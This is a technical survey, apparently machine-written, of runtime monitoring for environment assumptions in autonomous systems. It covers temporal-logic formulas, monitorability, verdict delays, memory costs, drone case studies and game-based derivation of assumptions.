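# Runtime monitoring of environment assumptions in autonomous systems, and the time it leaves to respond

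## What an environment assumption is and why a system should check it

An autonomous system, such as a driverless car or a submarine that inspects pipelines, is a machine that chooses its own actions based on sensor readings. Before it works near people, its engineers may try to prove that it will never, for example, touch another vehicle. The proof always depends on conditions outside the machine, such as other drivers changing lanes no faster than some speed, or the water being clear enough for the sonar. Such a condition is an *environment assumption*, and the property proved under it is the *guarantee*.

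In runtime monitoring, a small program called the *monitor* runs alongside the system and checks its environment assumptions. When an assumption fails, the monitor raises an alarm and the system takes a mitigating action, such as braking or handing control to a person. These actions take time, and the system has only the time between the alarm and the earliest moment the guarantee could break.

### The loop and the claim about it

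Seshia (2019), in *Introspective Environment Modeling*, starts from the standard engineering picture of a closed loop. Sensors send readings to the system, which commands actuators that change the environment, and the sensors detect the change. In a car with automatic braking, the loop runs from the camera through the software to the brakes, and back to the camera by way of the road. Engineers know far less about the environment's half of this loop than about the system's half, which they built.

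A proof covers a model of the loop, and something has to connect the model to the road. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the connection as a formula:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

Here m is the model, x is the offline material it is based on, such as training data, w is the real machine, e is the conditions the machine meets in operation, and u is all four together. If the model has the property Ĝ, and the assumption A holds for this pairing of model and world, then the real machine has the corresponding property G. Without A, the theorem that the model has Ĝ is still true, but it doesn't show that the machine has G.

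Researchers seldom write A down in a form that a program could check. Li and his co-authors extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance published between 2014 and 2024. Of the tags they assigned, 7.1% were for assumptions about the environment and other agents, and 35.5% were for properties of the mathematical abstraction. When they tried to formalize the assumptions, temporal logics, which most monitors take as input, made up 3.0% of the language features they needed.

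### What remains when the assumption fails

In its simplest form, the claim is an implication, "assumption → guarantee", which is logically true whenever the assumption is false. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, lay out the four combinations of the assumption and the guarantee each holding or failing. The system violates its specification only when the assumption holds and the guarantee does not. If the assumption fails, the system has met its specification whatever it does next.

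This matters most in *reactive synthesis*, where an algorithm constructs the controller from the specification and can exploit any freedom the specification leaves. Bloem and his co-authors imagine a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When the 101st plane arrives, a synthesized controller may stop serving planes altogether and still satisfy its specification. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) points out that a broken safety property stays broken in every future state. Under the plain implication, one violation therefore releases the controller from its obligation permanently, even after traffic thins out.

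Assumptions may also be unreliable from the start. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, warn that designers may choose them to make synthesis succeed rather than to describe the world. Their running example is an arbiter that shares a bus on a chip between two components. The arbiter must eventually grant every request, but must grant nothing while a third party has the bus locked. No controller can do both if the lock may stay on forever, so the specification includes the assumption that the lock never comes on, although nobody observed this about the third party.

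An alarm from a monitor therefore means that the proof no longer applies, not that an accident is coming. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues make this point in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, using a submarine that follows a pipeline on the sea floor and steers around obstacles. They assume, among other things, that the obstacle detector never misses an obstacle. While the detector is reporting an obstacle, that assumption does not affect safety, and an alarm about it would be noise. So they work out when the failure of each assumption could do harm, and monitor the combination of assumptions that applies at the moment.

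### Assumptions as formulas

A monitor can check an assumption only if the assumption has an exact meaning over time. That meaning is usually defined on a *trace*, the sequence of observed inputs, outputs and states, with one entry per time step. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) extends the ordinary operators "and", "or" and "not" with a few that refer to later steps of a trace. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) applies similar operators to real-valued signals such as speed, with time bounds in seconds.

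| Formula | True at the present step if | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| G p | p holds now and at every later step | The gap to the car ahead always stays above zero |
| F p | p holds now or at some later step | The traffic light eventually turns green |
| X p | p holds at the next step | The car brakes at the next step |
| G F p | p holds again and again, without end | The light keeps returning to green |
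| G[0, 2 s] p | p holds throughout the next two seconds | For two seconds, the neighbouring car drifts sideways at less than 0.5 m/s |

The difference between G and F affects whether a monitor can detect a violation. "The gap always stays above zero" is a *safety property*, so any violation happens at a definite step, and the trace up to that step proves it. "The light eventually turns green" is a *liveness property*, and no finite trace can prove a violation because a red light may still change later. Adding a deadline solves this, since a monitor can detect that the light has not turned green within 90 seconds.

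Synthesis from unrestricted LTL takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and much of the work on environment assumptions therefore uses a fragment called GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity of rank 1. *Spectra* (2019), which presents a specification language for reactive systems, describes GR(1) specifications as assumptions and guarantees about initial states, about all states, and about what must happen infinitely often. Written out, the form is

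(initialₑ ∧ G safeₑ ∧ G F liveₑ) → (initialₛ ∧ G safeₛ ∧ G F liveₛ)

with e for the environment and s for the system. There may be several live conditions on each side. For a car, the environment's half might read: the lane is empty at the start; no other vehicle moves more than one road segment per step; the light is green again and again. The system's half might read: the car starts at rest; it never shares a segment with another vehicle; it reaches its depot again and again. Synthesis then takes time polynomial in the number of states, though that number itself grows exponentially with the number of variables.

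GR(1) tools also limit where X may appear. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026), a paper on synthesizing supervisors for robots, lists the clauses that the tool slugs permits. A safety assumption may apply X to sensor inputs but not to the system's outputs, because the environment moves first in each step and cannot react to a command that the controller has not yet issued.

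Most GR(1) tools give the implication from assumptions to guarantees a stricter meaning than ordinary logic does. The system must keep its safety guarantees for at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions, so it matters which side breaks the rules first. Bloem and his co-authors show why with a server that must answer each request at the next step. The designers assume that requests never stop coming and that no client repeats a request before getting an answer. Under the plain implication, a server that never answers is correct, because the client must break an assumption by either repeating itself or falling silent for good. The strict reading rules this server out because it misses its deadline first. But if the server only has to answer "eventually", it is correct even under the strict reading, because there is no deadline to miss.

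Conner and his co-authors test for this defect before they run synthesis. They replace the guarantees with an unreachable goal and check whether the system can still win. If it can, it must be winning by making an assumption fail. The controller can therefore cause an assumption to fail during operation, and an alarm alone does not show whether the controller or the environment was responsible.

### A lane change, with numbers

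Seshia gives an example of an assumption about other drivers. An autonomous car travels at 20 m/s (about 45 mph) in the left lane of an arterial road, with nothing ahead of it. Five slower cars, A to E, are in a line in the right lane, and any of them might pull out. The autonomous car's LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances by laser, has a range of 300 m. Seshia supposes that it reports every car's position and velocity without error.

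The property one would like to guarantee is that the distance to every object stays above zero for all time:

G (for every object o: distance to o > 0)

No monitor can check this, because nobody has a list of every object. Seshia replaces it with a property that the sensors can check:

G[0, τ] (for every object o that the sensors now detect: distance to o > 0)

The new version covers only detected objects and a short window τ. Replacing the old property with the new one is sound only if the new one implies the old one over that window. It does here because the LiDAR covers the whole scene, but it would not on a blind bend. The replacement also requires the system to have quantities such as distance and velocity as plain numbers. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a mismatch here between learned perception, which typically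 works in a high-dimensional latent space, and notations like STL, which need a few well-defined state variables.

Next come the limits on the other cars. Seshia takes a braking distance of 40 m and allows the car 2 seconds to stop, so he sets τ to 2. Lanes are 3 m wide and cars at most 2 m wide, which leaves a gap of 1 m between two cars that each keep to the middle of their lane. Car B must not close that gap within 2 seconds, so its lateral speed has to stay below 0.5 m/s. Car A is nearer and has less time before the autonomous car is past it, so it may drift at up to 1 m/s. Cars C, D and E are beyond the braking distance and may do as they like. The assumption is then

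G[0, Δ] (v_A < 1 ∧ v_B < 0.5)

where Δ is the interval between sensor samples, a few milliseconds. The car evaluates the limits afresh at each sample.

The 2-second figure is wrong because a car covers 40 m in 2 seconds only if it holds 20 m/s, and a braking car slows down. Under constant braking its average speed is half its initial speed, so the stop takes 2 × 40 / 20 = 4 seconds, at a deceleration of 5 m/s². If car B is at the end of the braking distance, it has 4 seconds to close the gap, so its limit falls from 0.5 to 0.25 m/s. Car A's limit changes less. Seshia gives no distance for car A, but a limit of 1 m/s fits a car 20 m ahead. The braking car would reach that point after about 1.17 seconds, which lowers the limit to roughly 0.85 m/s.

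The error is dangerous because it makes the published assumption too permissive. Suppose car B is 37 m ahead and drifts left at 0.4 m/s. If we ignore B's forward motion, an autonomous car that brakes at once still reaches B after 2.9 seconds, travelling at about 5.5 m/s. By then B has moved 1.16 m sideways and is in the way. A monitor with the limit at 0.5 m/s would not have raised an alarm at any point.

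Even the corrected figure holds for only one road surface. Seshia gives a typical range of 24 to 48 m for braking distances from this speed. For a car at the far end, the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.42 m/s on the best surface and 0.21 m/s on the worst. The example also assumes that the controller reacts instantly, and any delay lowers these limits further.

### The general problem

The designer of the lane-change example knew that there were five cars and that their positions and velocities mattered. Seshia distinguishes three degrees of ignorance about an environment. Sometimes only *parameters* are missing, as when engineers know how a car brakes but not how slippery the road is. Sometimes the *dynamics* are missing, as when the sensors track car B but no one has a model of when its driver will pull out. Sometimes the *variables* are missing, because engineers cannot say in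 advance what will be on the road. Engineers can often estimate parameters using measurement and machine learning. Seshia's proposal is mainly for the other two cases, where they have no trustworthy model of the environment.

Sanjit Seshia's proposal, *introspective environment modeling*, first appeared in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which he wrote with Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry. The designer analyses the system, which is the known half of the loop, to work out which environments it can cope with, instead of modelling the environment directly.

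The formal problem has four groups of variables: the system's state x, the environment's state e, the sensor readings y and the actuator outputs z. The true specification Φ* refers to x and e. Since e is unknown, the engineers write a substitute Φ over x, y and z. They also need a sensor model Σ, the set of all sequences of readings the sensors could physically produce in some environment. In every environment consistent with Σ, a system that satisfies Φ must also satisfy Φ*. The task is to find an assumption Ψ, also over x, y and z only, such that the system satisfies Ψ ⇒ Φ in all those environments.

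Ψ does not contain e, so a monitor can evaluate it from data the system already has. But this only moves the difficulty into Σ. In the submarine example, one assumption is that the measured distance to an obstacle differs from the true distance by no more than a fixed error. The vehicle never observes the true distance, so Ruchkin and colleagues conclude that a monitor can confirm such a condition only with some probability. Seshia argues that realistic sensor models are hard to build but still easier than environment models, because there are far fewer types of sensor than possible environments.

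The problem as stated has two useless solutions. If Ψ is "false", the implication always holds, but the monitor always raises the alarm. If Ψ is Φ itself, the monitor raises the alarm only when the collision happens. Seshia therefore places three further requirements on Ψ.

An environment assumption must take little computation to monitor. The time and memory needed to evaluate it should grow more slowly than the length of the trace, and ideally not grow at all. A car that samples its sensors every 5 milliseconds collects 720,000 samples an hour, and a monitor that reread them all at each step would soon fall behind. The lane-change assumption easily meets this requirement because a monitor needs only a few recent samples to estimate the two velocities.

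The assumption Ψ must also fail well before any violation of the guarantee Φ, so that the system has time to fall back on a weaker specification that still preserves core safety properties. For controllers that work in discrete steps, Seshia requires at least T time units of warning before the guarantee is violated. He calls an assumption with this property *prescient*.

Finally, Ψ should be as weak as possible. One assumption is weaker than another if it permits every trace that the other permits, and more. "No car in the right lane ever moves sideways" would protect the autonomous car and be very easy to check, but ordinary drivers wander within their lanes all the time, so the car would keep leaving normal operation needlessly. For the arbiter on the chip, Georgescu and colleagues replace "the lock never comes on" with the much weaker "the lock comes off again and again", and a controller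 can still deliver every original guarantee. However, the replacement is a liveness property, so no monitor could ever detect that it had failed.

In a revision of the 2016 paper, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) acknowledge that an assumption a monitor can check efficiently may have to be stronger than the weakest sufficient one. They would also like the assumption to translate into an explanation a human operator can understand, which further narrows the choice. A later revision of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* reports that extracting monitorable assumptions had worked in "very simple cases", but still lists turning environment assumptions into runtime monitors as a largely unsolved problem.

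## How a monitor evaluates a temporal-logic assumption

An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite trace, but a monitor has only a finite prefix of it. Under the usual rule, given in Henzinger and Saraç's *Monitorability Under Assumptions*, the verdict is *true* once every infinite continuation of that prefix satisfies the formula, *false* once every one violates it, and *undecided* otherwise.

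For a safety property G p, the verdict becomes *false* at the first step without p. It never becomes *true*, because p could still fail at a later step. While such an assumption holds, the monitor therefore reports *undecided* at every step, and the system has to treat that as permission to continue. For F p, the verdict becomes *true* at the first step with p, and no finite trace makes it *false*. For G F p, the verdict stays *undecided*, because after any finite trace p might keep returning or might never hold again. *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems* (Schirmer, Torens and colleagues) gives G F p as an example of a property that no monitoring language can handle.

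### Which formulas a monitor can decide

Henzinger and Saraç call a formula *monitorable* if, after any finite trace, some finite continuation would lead to a verdict of true or false. This requirement is weak because the continuation only has to be possible. For example, the assumption "no other vehicle moves more than one road segment per step, and the light is green again and again" is monitorable because a vehicle could always jump two segments and make it false. But if no vehicle breaks the limit and the light stays red forever, the assumption is false and the monitor never reports it. The assumptions in a GR(1) specification typically have this form, so calling them monitorable doesn't guarantee that a monitor will detect a violation.

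*On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a monitor must detect either every violation of a formula or every satisfaction of it. The traffic assumption fails this test. The paper identifies which formulas pass it in metric temporal logic (MTL), which adds time bounds to the operators of LTL. If no temporal operator is negated, a monitor can detect every violation as long as each "eventually" and each "until" has a deadline, while "always" needs no deadline. If every operator has a time bound, the monitor reaches *true* or *false* on every trace. It makes no difference how deeply the operators are nested.

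Ideally a monitor would also give each verdict at the earliest step at which the trace justifies it. Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues (2025), in *Time for Timed Monitorability*, proved that no algorithm can do this for every MTL formula. Amara and colleagues explain that such an algorithm would have to give the verdict *true* before the first observation for any formula that is true of every possible trace, and no algorithm can decide which MTL formulas those are. The monitors of Amara and colleagues give only correct verdicts but may give them late.

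### A monitor with one bit of memory

Suppose a driverless car relies on pedestrians to obey the signal at a crossing. Let a mean "the pedestrian light is red" and b mean "a pedestrian steps onto the crossing". The assumption is

G(a → ¬X b)

or in words, whenever the light is red, nobody steps out at the next step. The formula refers to the future, but the monitor can check it by looking back. Each time a pedestrian steps out, it only needs to know whether the light was red one step earlier, and one stored bit is enough for that. The bit starts at 0, and the monitor does two things at each step:

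1. If the bit is 1 and b holds now, it reports *false*.
2. Otherwise it sets the bit to 1 if a holds now, and to 0 if not.

| Step | Light red (a) | Pedestrian steps out (b) | Bit before | Verdict | Bit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | 0 | undecided | 1 |
| 2 | no | no | 1 | undecided | 0 |
| 3 | yes | yes | 0 | undecided | 1 |
| 4 | yes | no | 1 | undecided | 1 |
| 5 | no | yes | 1 | false | – |

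At step 3 a pedestrian steps out while the light is red, but this does not violate the formula because the light was not red at step 2. At step 5 the light is no longer red, but stepping out violates the formula because the light was red at step 4. An engineer who wanted neither result would have to write a different assumption.

Once a monitor's verdict is *false*, it stays *false*. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2019), in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets*, point out that the monitor is then useless, even if the system has dealt with the problem. They therefore add a reset signal, which makes the monitor start evaluating the formula again from the current step. Unlike a restart, a reset keeps everything the monitor has inferred about the system's state.

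The one-bit monitor extends easily to a window of k steps. If nobody may step out during the k steps after a red light, the formula becomes

G(a → ¬X b ∧ ¬XX b ∧ … ∧ ¬Xᵏ b)

where Xᵏ stands for k X's in a row. A counter replaces the bit. The monitor sets it to k whenever the light is red and otherwise counts down towards 0, and it reports *false* if a pedestrian steps out while the counter left over from the previous step is above 0. At one sample every 5 milliseconds, a window of one second has 200 steps, and the counter fits into 8 bits.

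The formula G(a → ¬Xᵏ b) is shorter but needs more memory to monitor. It forbids stepping out only at the kth step after a red light, so the monitor has to store the colour of the light at each of the last k steps. For the same one-second interval, that takes 200 bits.

### Time bounds, margins and delay

All these monitors report a violation at the step where it happens, but monitors for some assumptions with a time bound do not. This matters because the system cannot respond until the monitor reports the violation.

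Besides *true* and *false*, STL allows a numerical verdict called *robustness*. Its sign shows whether the signal satisfies the formula, and its size shows by how much. For a condition like "speed below 0.5 m/s", the robustness is 0.5 minus the speed. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. G takes the minimum over its window, and F takes the maximum.

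*RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025), a paper on a software library for monitoring STL, gives the example of a signal that must never exceed 1.1. One controller keeps the signal at least 0.048 below the limit, so its robustness is +0.048. Another lets the signal exceed the limit by as much as 0.198, so its robustness is −0.198.

Robustness can be misleading when a formula combines several signals. In another example, a request signal of 3 or more must be followed by a grant signal of 3 or more within 5 time units. On one trace, the grant falls short by 2, but the robustness is only −1. The request exceeds its threshold by 1, so the smallest change that would satisfy the formula is to lower the request below that threshold. An extension of STL that distinguishes inputs from outputs holds the request fixed and gives −2.

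To see how a verdict gets delayed, return to car B, which may pull out in front of the autonomous car. Suppose the assumption is that after car B starts signalling, it drifts sideways at less than 0.5 m/s for two seconds:

G(signal → G[0, 2 s] v_B < 0.5)

Car B signals at time 0, and the sensors report its lateral speed every half second. The table shows three ways of judging the part after the arrow.

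| Time (s) | v_B (m/s) | Margin | Delayed verdict | Eager verdict | Possible robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | none yet | undecided | at most 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | none yet | undecided | at most 0.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.1 | none yet | false | at most −0.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | none yet | false | at most −0.1 |
| 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | false (−0.1) | false | exactly −0.1 |

The RTAMT library delays its verdict by computing how far into the future the formula refers, waiting that long, and then evaluating an equivalent formula about the past. For nested operators the upper bounds add up, so a 2-second window inside a 5-second window means a 7-second wait. *Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL* (2026) calls this span the formula's *horizon*.

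The eager verdict becomes *false* as soon as one sample breaks the limit. In the example, it arrives one second earlier, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 20 metres. In the last column, the range of possible robustness narrows with every sample, which gives both an early verdict and a margin. *mstlo* (2026) describes another STL library, which implements all three methods and lets users trade the detail and speed of verdicts against the amount of computation.

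Eager evaluation doesn't help with the violation of a deadline. Schirmer and colleagues quote a flight rule for an experimental NASA aircraft:

G(takeoff command → F[0, 40 s] altitude ≥ 600 ft)

An eager monitor can confirm the rule early if the aircraft climbs quickly, but if the aircraft never leaves the runway, the monitor can't report a violation until the 40 seconds are over. With a bounded "always", the monitor can report a violation at once but has to wait until the end of the window to confirm that the rule held. Because violations trigger the alarm, an assumption of the form "this will happen within d seconds" can reduce the system's warning time by up to d seconds. A monitor that also takes into account how fast the aircraft can climb could sometimes raise the alarm before the deadline.

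*Synchronous Observers Revisited for Runtime Verification of Lustre Using STL* (2026) reports an experiment that ran eight monitors with eager verdicts on two case studies. The monitors, written in Lustre, a language for embedded controllers, reached a verdict on every bounded property before its horizon ended. This result depends on the traces, because no monitor can confirm that G[0, 2 s] p holds until the two seconds are up.

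### Memory and computing time

The monitors for the crossing were made by hand, but tools can also generate monitors from a formula. They do this in several ways, which differ mainly in what they store between steps. *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2021) compares two of them.

An *automaton* stores only its current state and looks up the next one in a table, so the time per step is constant and the memory doesn't grow with the trace. But the table can be huge. For G(a → ¬Xᵏ b), the automaton needs a separate state for every possible sequence of a's values over the last k steps, so it has 2ᵏ states, over a million for k = 20. Some tools avoid writing out the table by encoding it as a *binary decision diagram*, a compact graph of a Boolean function.

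*Formula rewriting* stores the formula itself and changes it after each observation. The method relies on the fact that "always φ" means "φ now, and always φ from the next step on". After a step with a red light, G(a → ¬X b) becomes

¬b ∧ G(a → ¬X b)

If a pedestrian steps out next, the formula reduces to *false*; otherwise, its first part disappears. Rewriting needs no table, but the stored formula can grow. In the version with a window of k steps, every red step adds k new conditions, most of them duplicates that the monitor takes time to remove.

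In *stream runtime verification*, engineers describe the monitor using equations between streams, which are sequences of values with one value per time step. In Lola, one of the languages for this, the crossing monitor takes a single equation, here in slightly simplified notation:

ok = ¬(a[−1 | false] ∧ b[now])

The term `a[−1 | false]` means the value of `a` one step earlier, or "false" if there is no earlier step. `ok` returns to true after a violation, so the monitor can also report the next one. Because the equations specify how far back they refer, a tool can calculate before the system starts how much memory the monitor will need, however long the system runs.

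This guarantee limits what engineers may write. Schirmer and colleagues explain that an average over a one-second window needs little memory, because the monitor can combine partial results and discard the individual readings. A median requires the monitor to keep every reading, and when readings arrive at irregular times, any number may fall within the second. Memory is also unbounded if the monitor must track an unknown number of objects, such as waypoints added during a flight.

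For STL, most of the computation is finding a minimum or maximum over a sliding window. The monitor can do this without searching the whole window at every step. For a minimum, it can drop every stored reading larger than the newest one, because the newest will stay in the window longer. In the worst case, a 2-second window sampled every 5 milliseconds still requires storing about 400 readings.

Published measurements suggest that computation takes far less time than waiting for a verdict. In *Synchronous Observers Revisited for Runtime Verification of Lustre Using STL*, properties with tight bounds took a few nanoseconds per step when compiled to C, and even the slowest monitor ran well within a control period of milliseconds. *SENTIL* (2026), which describes a tool for probabilistic temporal logic, reports an average of 2.1 milliseconds from sensor measurement to detection in a driving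 simulator, including the time to send data over a network. By comparison, the delayed verdict about car B came one second later than necessary.

Memory figures are harder to compare. According to *SENTIL*, its memory use depends only on the longest time bound, while RTAMT keeps the entire signal history. But Yamaguchi and colleagues describe RTAMT's discrete-time monitors as using bounded resources.

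### Monitoring a property with the help of an assumption

The monitors described so far check whether an assumption holds. In a related technique, *assumption-based runtime verification*, the monitor treats an assumption as true and uses it to evaluate another property.

Cimatti and colleagues use a water heater to show how a model of the system helps a monitor. The monitor can see the temperature and the on-switch, and it checks that whenever someone switches the heater on, the water eventually reaches 100 degrees. Without a model, no finite trace can violate this property. In their model, the water warms by 10 to 20 degrees per step while the heater is on and cools while it is off, and faults are permanent. Suppose that after someone switches the heater on, the temperature goes from 0 to 20 and then down to 10. Under the model, only a fault can cause this drop, so the water will never reach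 100 degrees and the verdict is *false*.

The monitor tracks all runs of the model that fit the observations. If every such run satisfies the property, the verdict is *true under the assumption*, and if every such run violates it, the verdict is *false under the assumption*. If some satisfy it and others violate it, the property is undecided. If no run fits the observations, the verdict is *out of model*.

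In a small example from the 2019 paper, the property is that p never occurs and the assumption is that p occurs at most once. When p occurs, the verdict is *false*. After a reset, the verdict is *true*, because the one permitted p has already occurred. If p occurs again, the verdict is *out of model*.

The alarm *out of model* means that the assumption has failed, so this type of monitor can also serve as an assumption monitor. To use it this way, an engineer supplies the environment assumption as the model and a trivial property such as "true", which leaves *out of model* as the only possible alarm. Like any monitor, it can't detect the failure of a liveness assumption, because the observations so far always fit some run of the model.

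If an assumption is wrong, the monitor may give a wrong verdict before it detects the error. Suppose the water in the heater cooled from 20 to 10 degrees because someone topped up the tank. The monitor still infers a permanent fault and reports that the property is violated. If the temperature then rises to 25, no run of the model matches the observations, and the verdict changes to *out of model*. By then, the system has acted on the false verdict for at least one step.

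It can therefore be useful to separate assumptions about the sensors from assumptions about the environment. In Seshia's formulation, the sensor model Σ describes which readings the sensors can physically produce. An engineer could use Σ as the model and the environment assumption as the property. A verdict of *false* would then mean that the environment has violated the assumption, and *out of model* would mean that the sensors are faulty or that Σ describes them incorrectly.

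Henzinger and Saraç study how much such assumptions help in general. The property "every request eventually gets an answer" is normally not monitorable, but an assumption can make it monitorable. If the monitor may assume that two requests in a row without an answer mean that no answer will ever come, it can report a violation at the second request. They also construct, for any property, three different assumptions that would make it monitorable. Two of the three are liveness assumptions, so no monitor could detect their failure.

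A stronger assumption can make a monitorable property unmonitorable. Henzinger and Saraç give the example "a never happens, and from some point on only c happens". Without any assumption, this property is monitorable because an a would make it false. Under the assumption that a never happens, the monitor can no longer reach any verdict. An assumption also may not reduce the total work. They describe a property that needs k counters to monitor, or fewer if an assumption holds, but monitoring that assumption takes exactly as many counters as it saves.

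### Incomplete and noisy observations

A truck may block the LiDAR's view of car B for half a second. To handle such gaps, Cimatti and colleagues (2019) treat an observation as a set of possibilities, and a complete gap in the data as the set of all possibilities. The monitor keeps a *belief state*, the set of all states the system could be in given the observations and the model. When data are missing, the belief state grows, and more verdicts are undecided.

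This makes *undecided* ambiguous for assumptions of the form G p. The verdict means that p has held so far if the data is complete, but if data is missing, p may already have failed unobserved. A system that continues whenever the verdict is *undecided* will continue in both cases, unless its designers limit how long it can go without seeing car B.

With noisy data, the monitor evaluates an estimate of the world, but a robustness threshold can keep it from missing violations. If the measured speed of car B is off by at most 0.1 m/s, raising an alarm whenever the robustness is 0.1 or below catches every true violation of the limit. It also causes false alarms when the measured speed is between 0.4 and 0.5 m/s but the true speed is within the limit.

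Smoothing the data reduces false alarms but delays detection. In *Assumption Monitoring of Temporal Task Planning Using Stream Runtime Verification*, Gorostiaga, Zudaire and colleagues (2022) give the equation for the filter they apply to a drone's position. If the measured position jumps suddenly, the filtered value covers about 53% of the jump at the first sample, 86% by the second and 99% by the third. A drone that strays just over a limit would therefore set off the alarm a few samples late.

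### Assumption monitors on drones

The filter belongs to a pair of studies in which the same research group monitored the assumptions behind drone missions. The first, *Assumption Monitoring Using Runtime Verification for UAV Temporal Task Plan Executions* (Zudaire, Gorostiaga and colleagues, 2021), uses a synthesis tool to generate the drone's plan from a temporal-logic specification. The tool divides the terrain into cells instead of working with continuous positions, and plans with events such as "go to cell i" and "arrived at cell i".

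Some of the assumptions are *explicit*, meaning that they appear in the model that the tool uses:

- A command to fly to a cell eventually leads to arrival there.
- The drone doesn't arrive at any other cell first.
- When the drone looks for a person in a cell, the sensor answers before the drone leaves the cell.

The first of these is a liveness property, so a monitor can't refute it as it stands. To check the second, Zudaire and colleagues store the drone's current destination in a stream and compare every arrival with it.

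Other assumptions are *implicit*: they connect the model to the real terrain, but the specification doesn't state them. One is that a photograph taken in a cell covers the whole cell, which is only true if the drone is close to the centre and nearly level. If a gust tilts the drone during a search and rescue mission, the photograph misses part of the cell. The plan still finishes, and the rescuers conclude that the missing person is not in the area. Zudaire and colleagues call this a *silent mission failure*, because the user can't tell it from a success.

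The monitor checks the drone throughout each picture capture, which can take several seconds. The drone must stay within 1 metre of its target point and above 8 metres, and must not roll or pitch by more than 0.0523 radians (3 degrees). These conditions are stricter than full coverage requires, so the monitor may reject some good pictures.

Even specialists can write such conditions incorrectly. The shortened roll test printed in the 2021 paper omits the absolute value, so a steep roll in one direction would pass. The 2022 version corrects this, but its altitude test only requires the drone to be above 0 metres. The software on the drone may have differed from both listings.

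For the real flights, the group used a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small quadcopter, carrying a Raspberry Pi Zero W that recorded the flight data. The drone flew at 8.5 metres over an area of 116 cells, each 4 by 4 metres, with a no-fly zone. The monitors checked the logs after the drone landed. At that point a monitor can still warn the rescuers that a negative search result is unreliable, but it can't send the drone back for another picture. Zudaire and colleagues report that the monitors detected violations, but not how many violations there were or how many missions would otherwise have passed as successful.

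Monitoring during flight was done only in simulation, with a fixed-wing aircraft that patrolled three locations at a height of 100 metres while the wind gradually increased. The monitor predicted the flight path and estimated by how much the aircraft would miss its next location. On the second leg from A to B, the predicted error exceeded 100 metres, and the system calculated new trajectories until it found one that would reach B. After the second visit to C, the wind was too strong and the aircraft was commanded to return to its launch point. In another simulation, the synthesized plan itself received the monitor's warnings and skipped a location the aircraft was going to miss.

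The overhead measurements are encouraging but incomplete. The monitors in the real-flight study used no more than about 13.4 megabytes of memory, and memory use stayed practically constant in the simulations too, as the theory of stream monitoring predicts. Both papers describe the computing time per event as constant and the interference with navigation as negligible, but neither reports processor load or the time from an event to the alarm. Even a constant computing time may not be short, because the predictive monitor simulates up to 200 seconds of flight in steps of 0.05 seconds, so a single evaluation can take 4,000 steps.

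## How assumptions are derived from a specification or from simulations

The drone monitors checked conditions that engineers had written by hand. For many systems, nobody has written such conditions, but they can be computed in two ways. The first uses only the specification to determine what the environment must not do for a controller to exist. The second uses test runs on a simulation model of the system to learn which inputs the system can handle.

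### Synthesis as a game

A specification is *unrealizable* if no controller can satisfy it against every behaviour of the environment. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) treats such a specification as incomplete and computes the missing assumption using a game on a graph. At each step the system chooses its outputs, then the environment chooses the inputs, and each choice follows an edge to a new position. The system wins if the resulting infinite trace satisfies the specification.

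One of their examples has a single input and a single output. Suppose the input means that a part arrives on a conveyor belt, and the output means that a robot arm picks up a part. The arm must pick at the step after each arrival, and after each pick it must rest for a step:

G(part → X pick) ∧ G(pick → X ¬pick)

The game has four positions, which differ in what the arm has to do next.

| Position | Arm's move | If no part arrives | If a part arrives |
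|---|---|---|---|
| Free | wait | Free | Must pick |
| Free | pick | Must rest | Stuck |
| Must pick | pick | Must rest | Stuck |
| Must rest | wait | Free | Must pick |
| Stuck | none is legal | – | – |

In the position "stuck", the arm has just picked and a part has just arrived, so the arm must both pick and rest. The belt can force the arm into this position within two steps by delivering a part every time, so the specification is unrealizable.

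A safety assumption in this game is a set of edges that the environment never takes. The obvious way to make it minimal is to remove as few edges as possible. If the arm starts in "free", removing either of two edges is enough for it to win. If the assumption rules out arrivals while the arm is waiting in "free", the arm can win only by waiting forever. If it instead rules out arrivals in the "must pick" row, the arm wins as long as it never picks without being prompted, even though the specification allows unprompted picks.

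Both solutions rule out behaviour that the specification permits. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore require that an assumption remove an edge only if taking it makes a violation certain. To find these edges, their algorithm computes all positions from which the system and the environment could together satisfy the safety part of the specification. It then removes every environment edge that leaves this set. They prove that the removed edges form the smallest set that meets the condition and is enough for the safety part, and that the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

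For the robot arm, the algorithm removes the two edges that lead to "stuck". The resulting assumption is that no part arrives during a step in which the arm picks. It no longer applies if the arm breaks one of its own rules first. A monitor can check this assumption by comparing two signals at each step.

But the alarm comes very late, because each removed edge leads, by construction, to a position from which the guarantee cannot be met even if the environment cooperates. For example, when a part arrives during a pick, the arm breaks a rule at the next step whatever it does. Later methods leave a warning period by removing edges further upstream.

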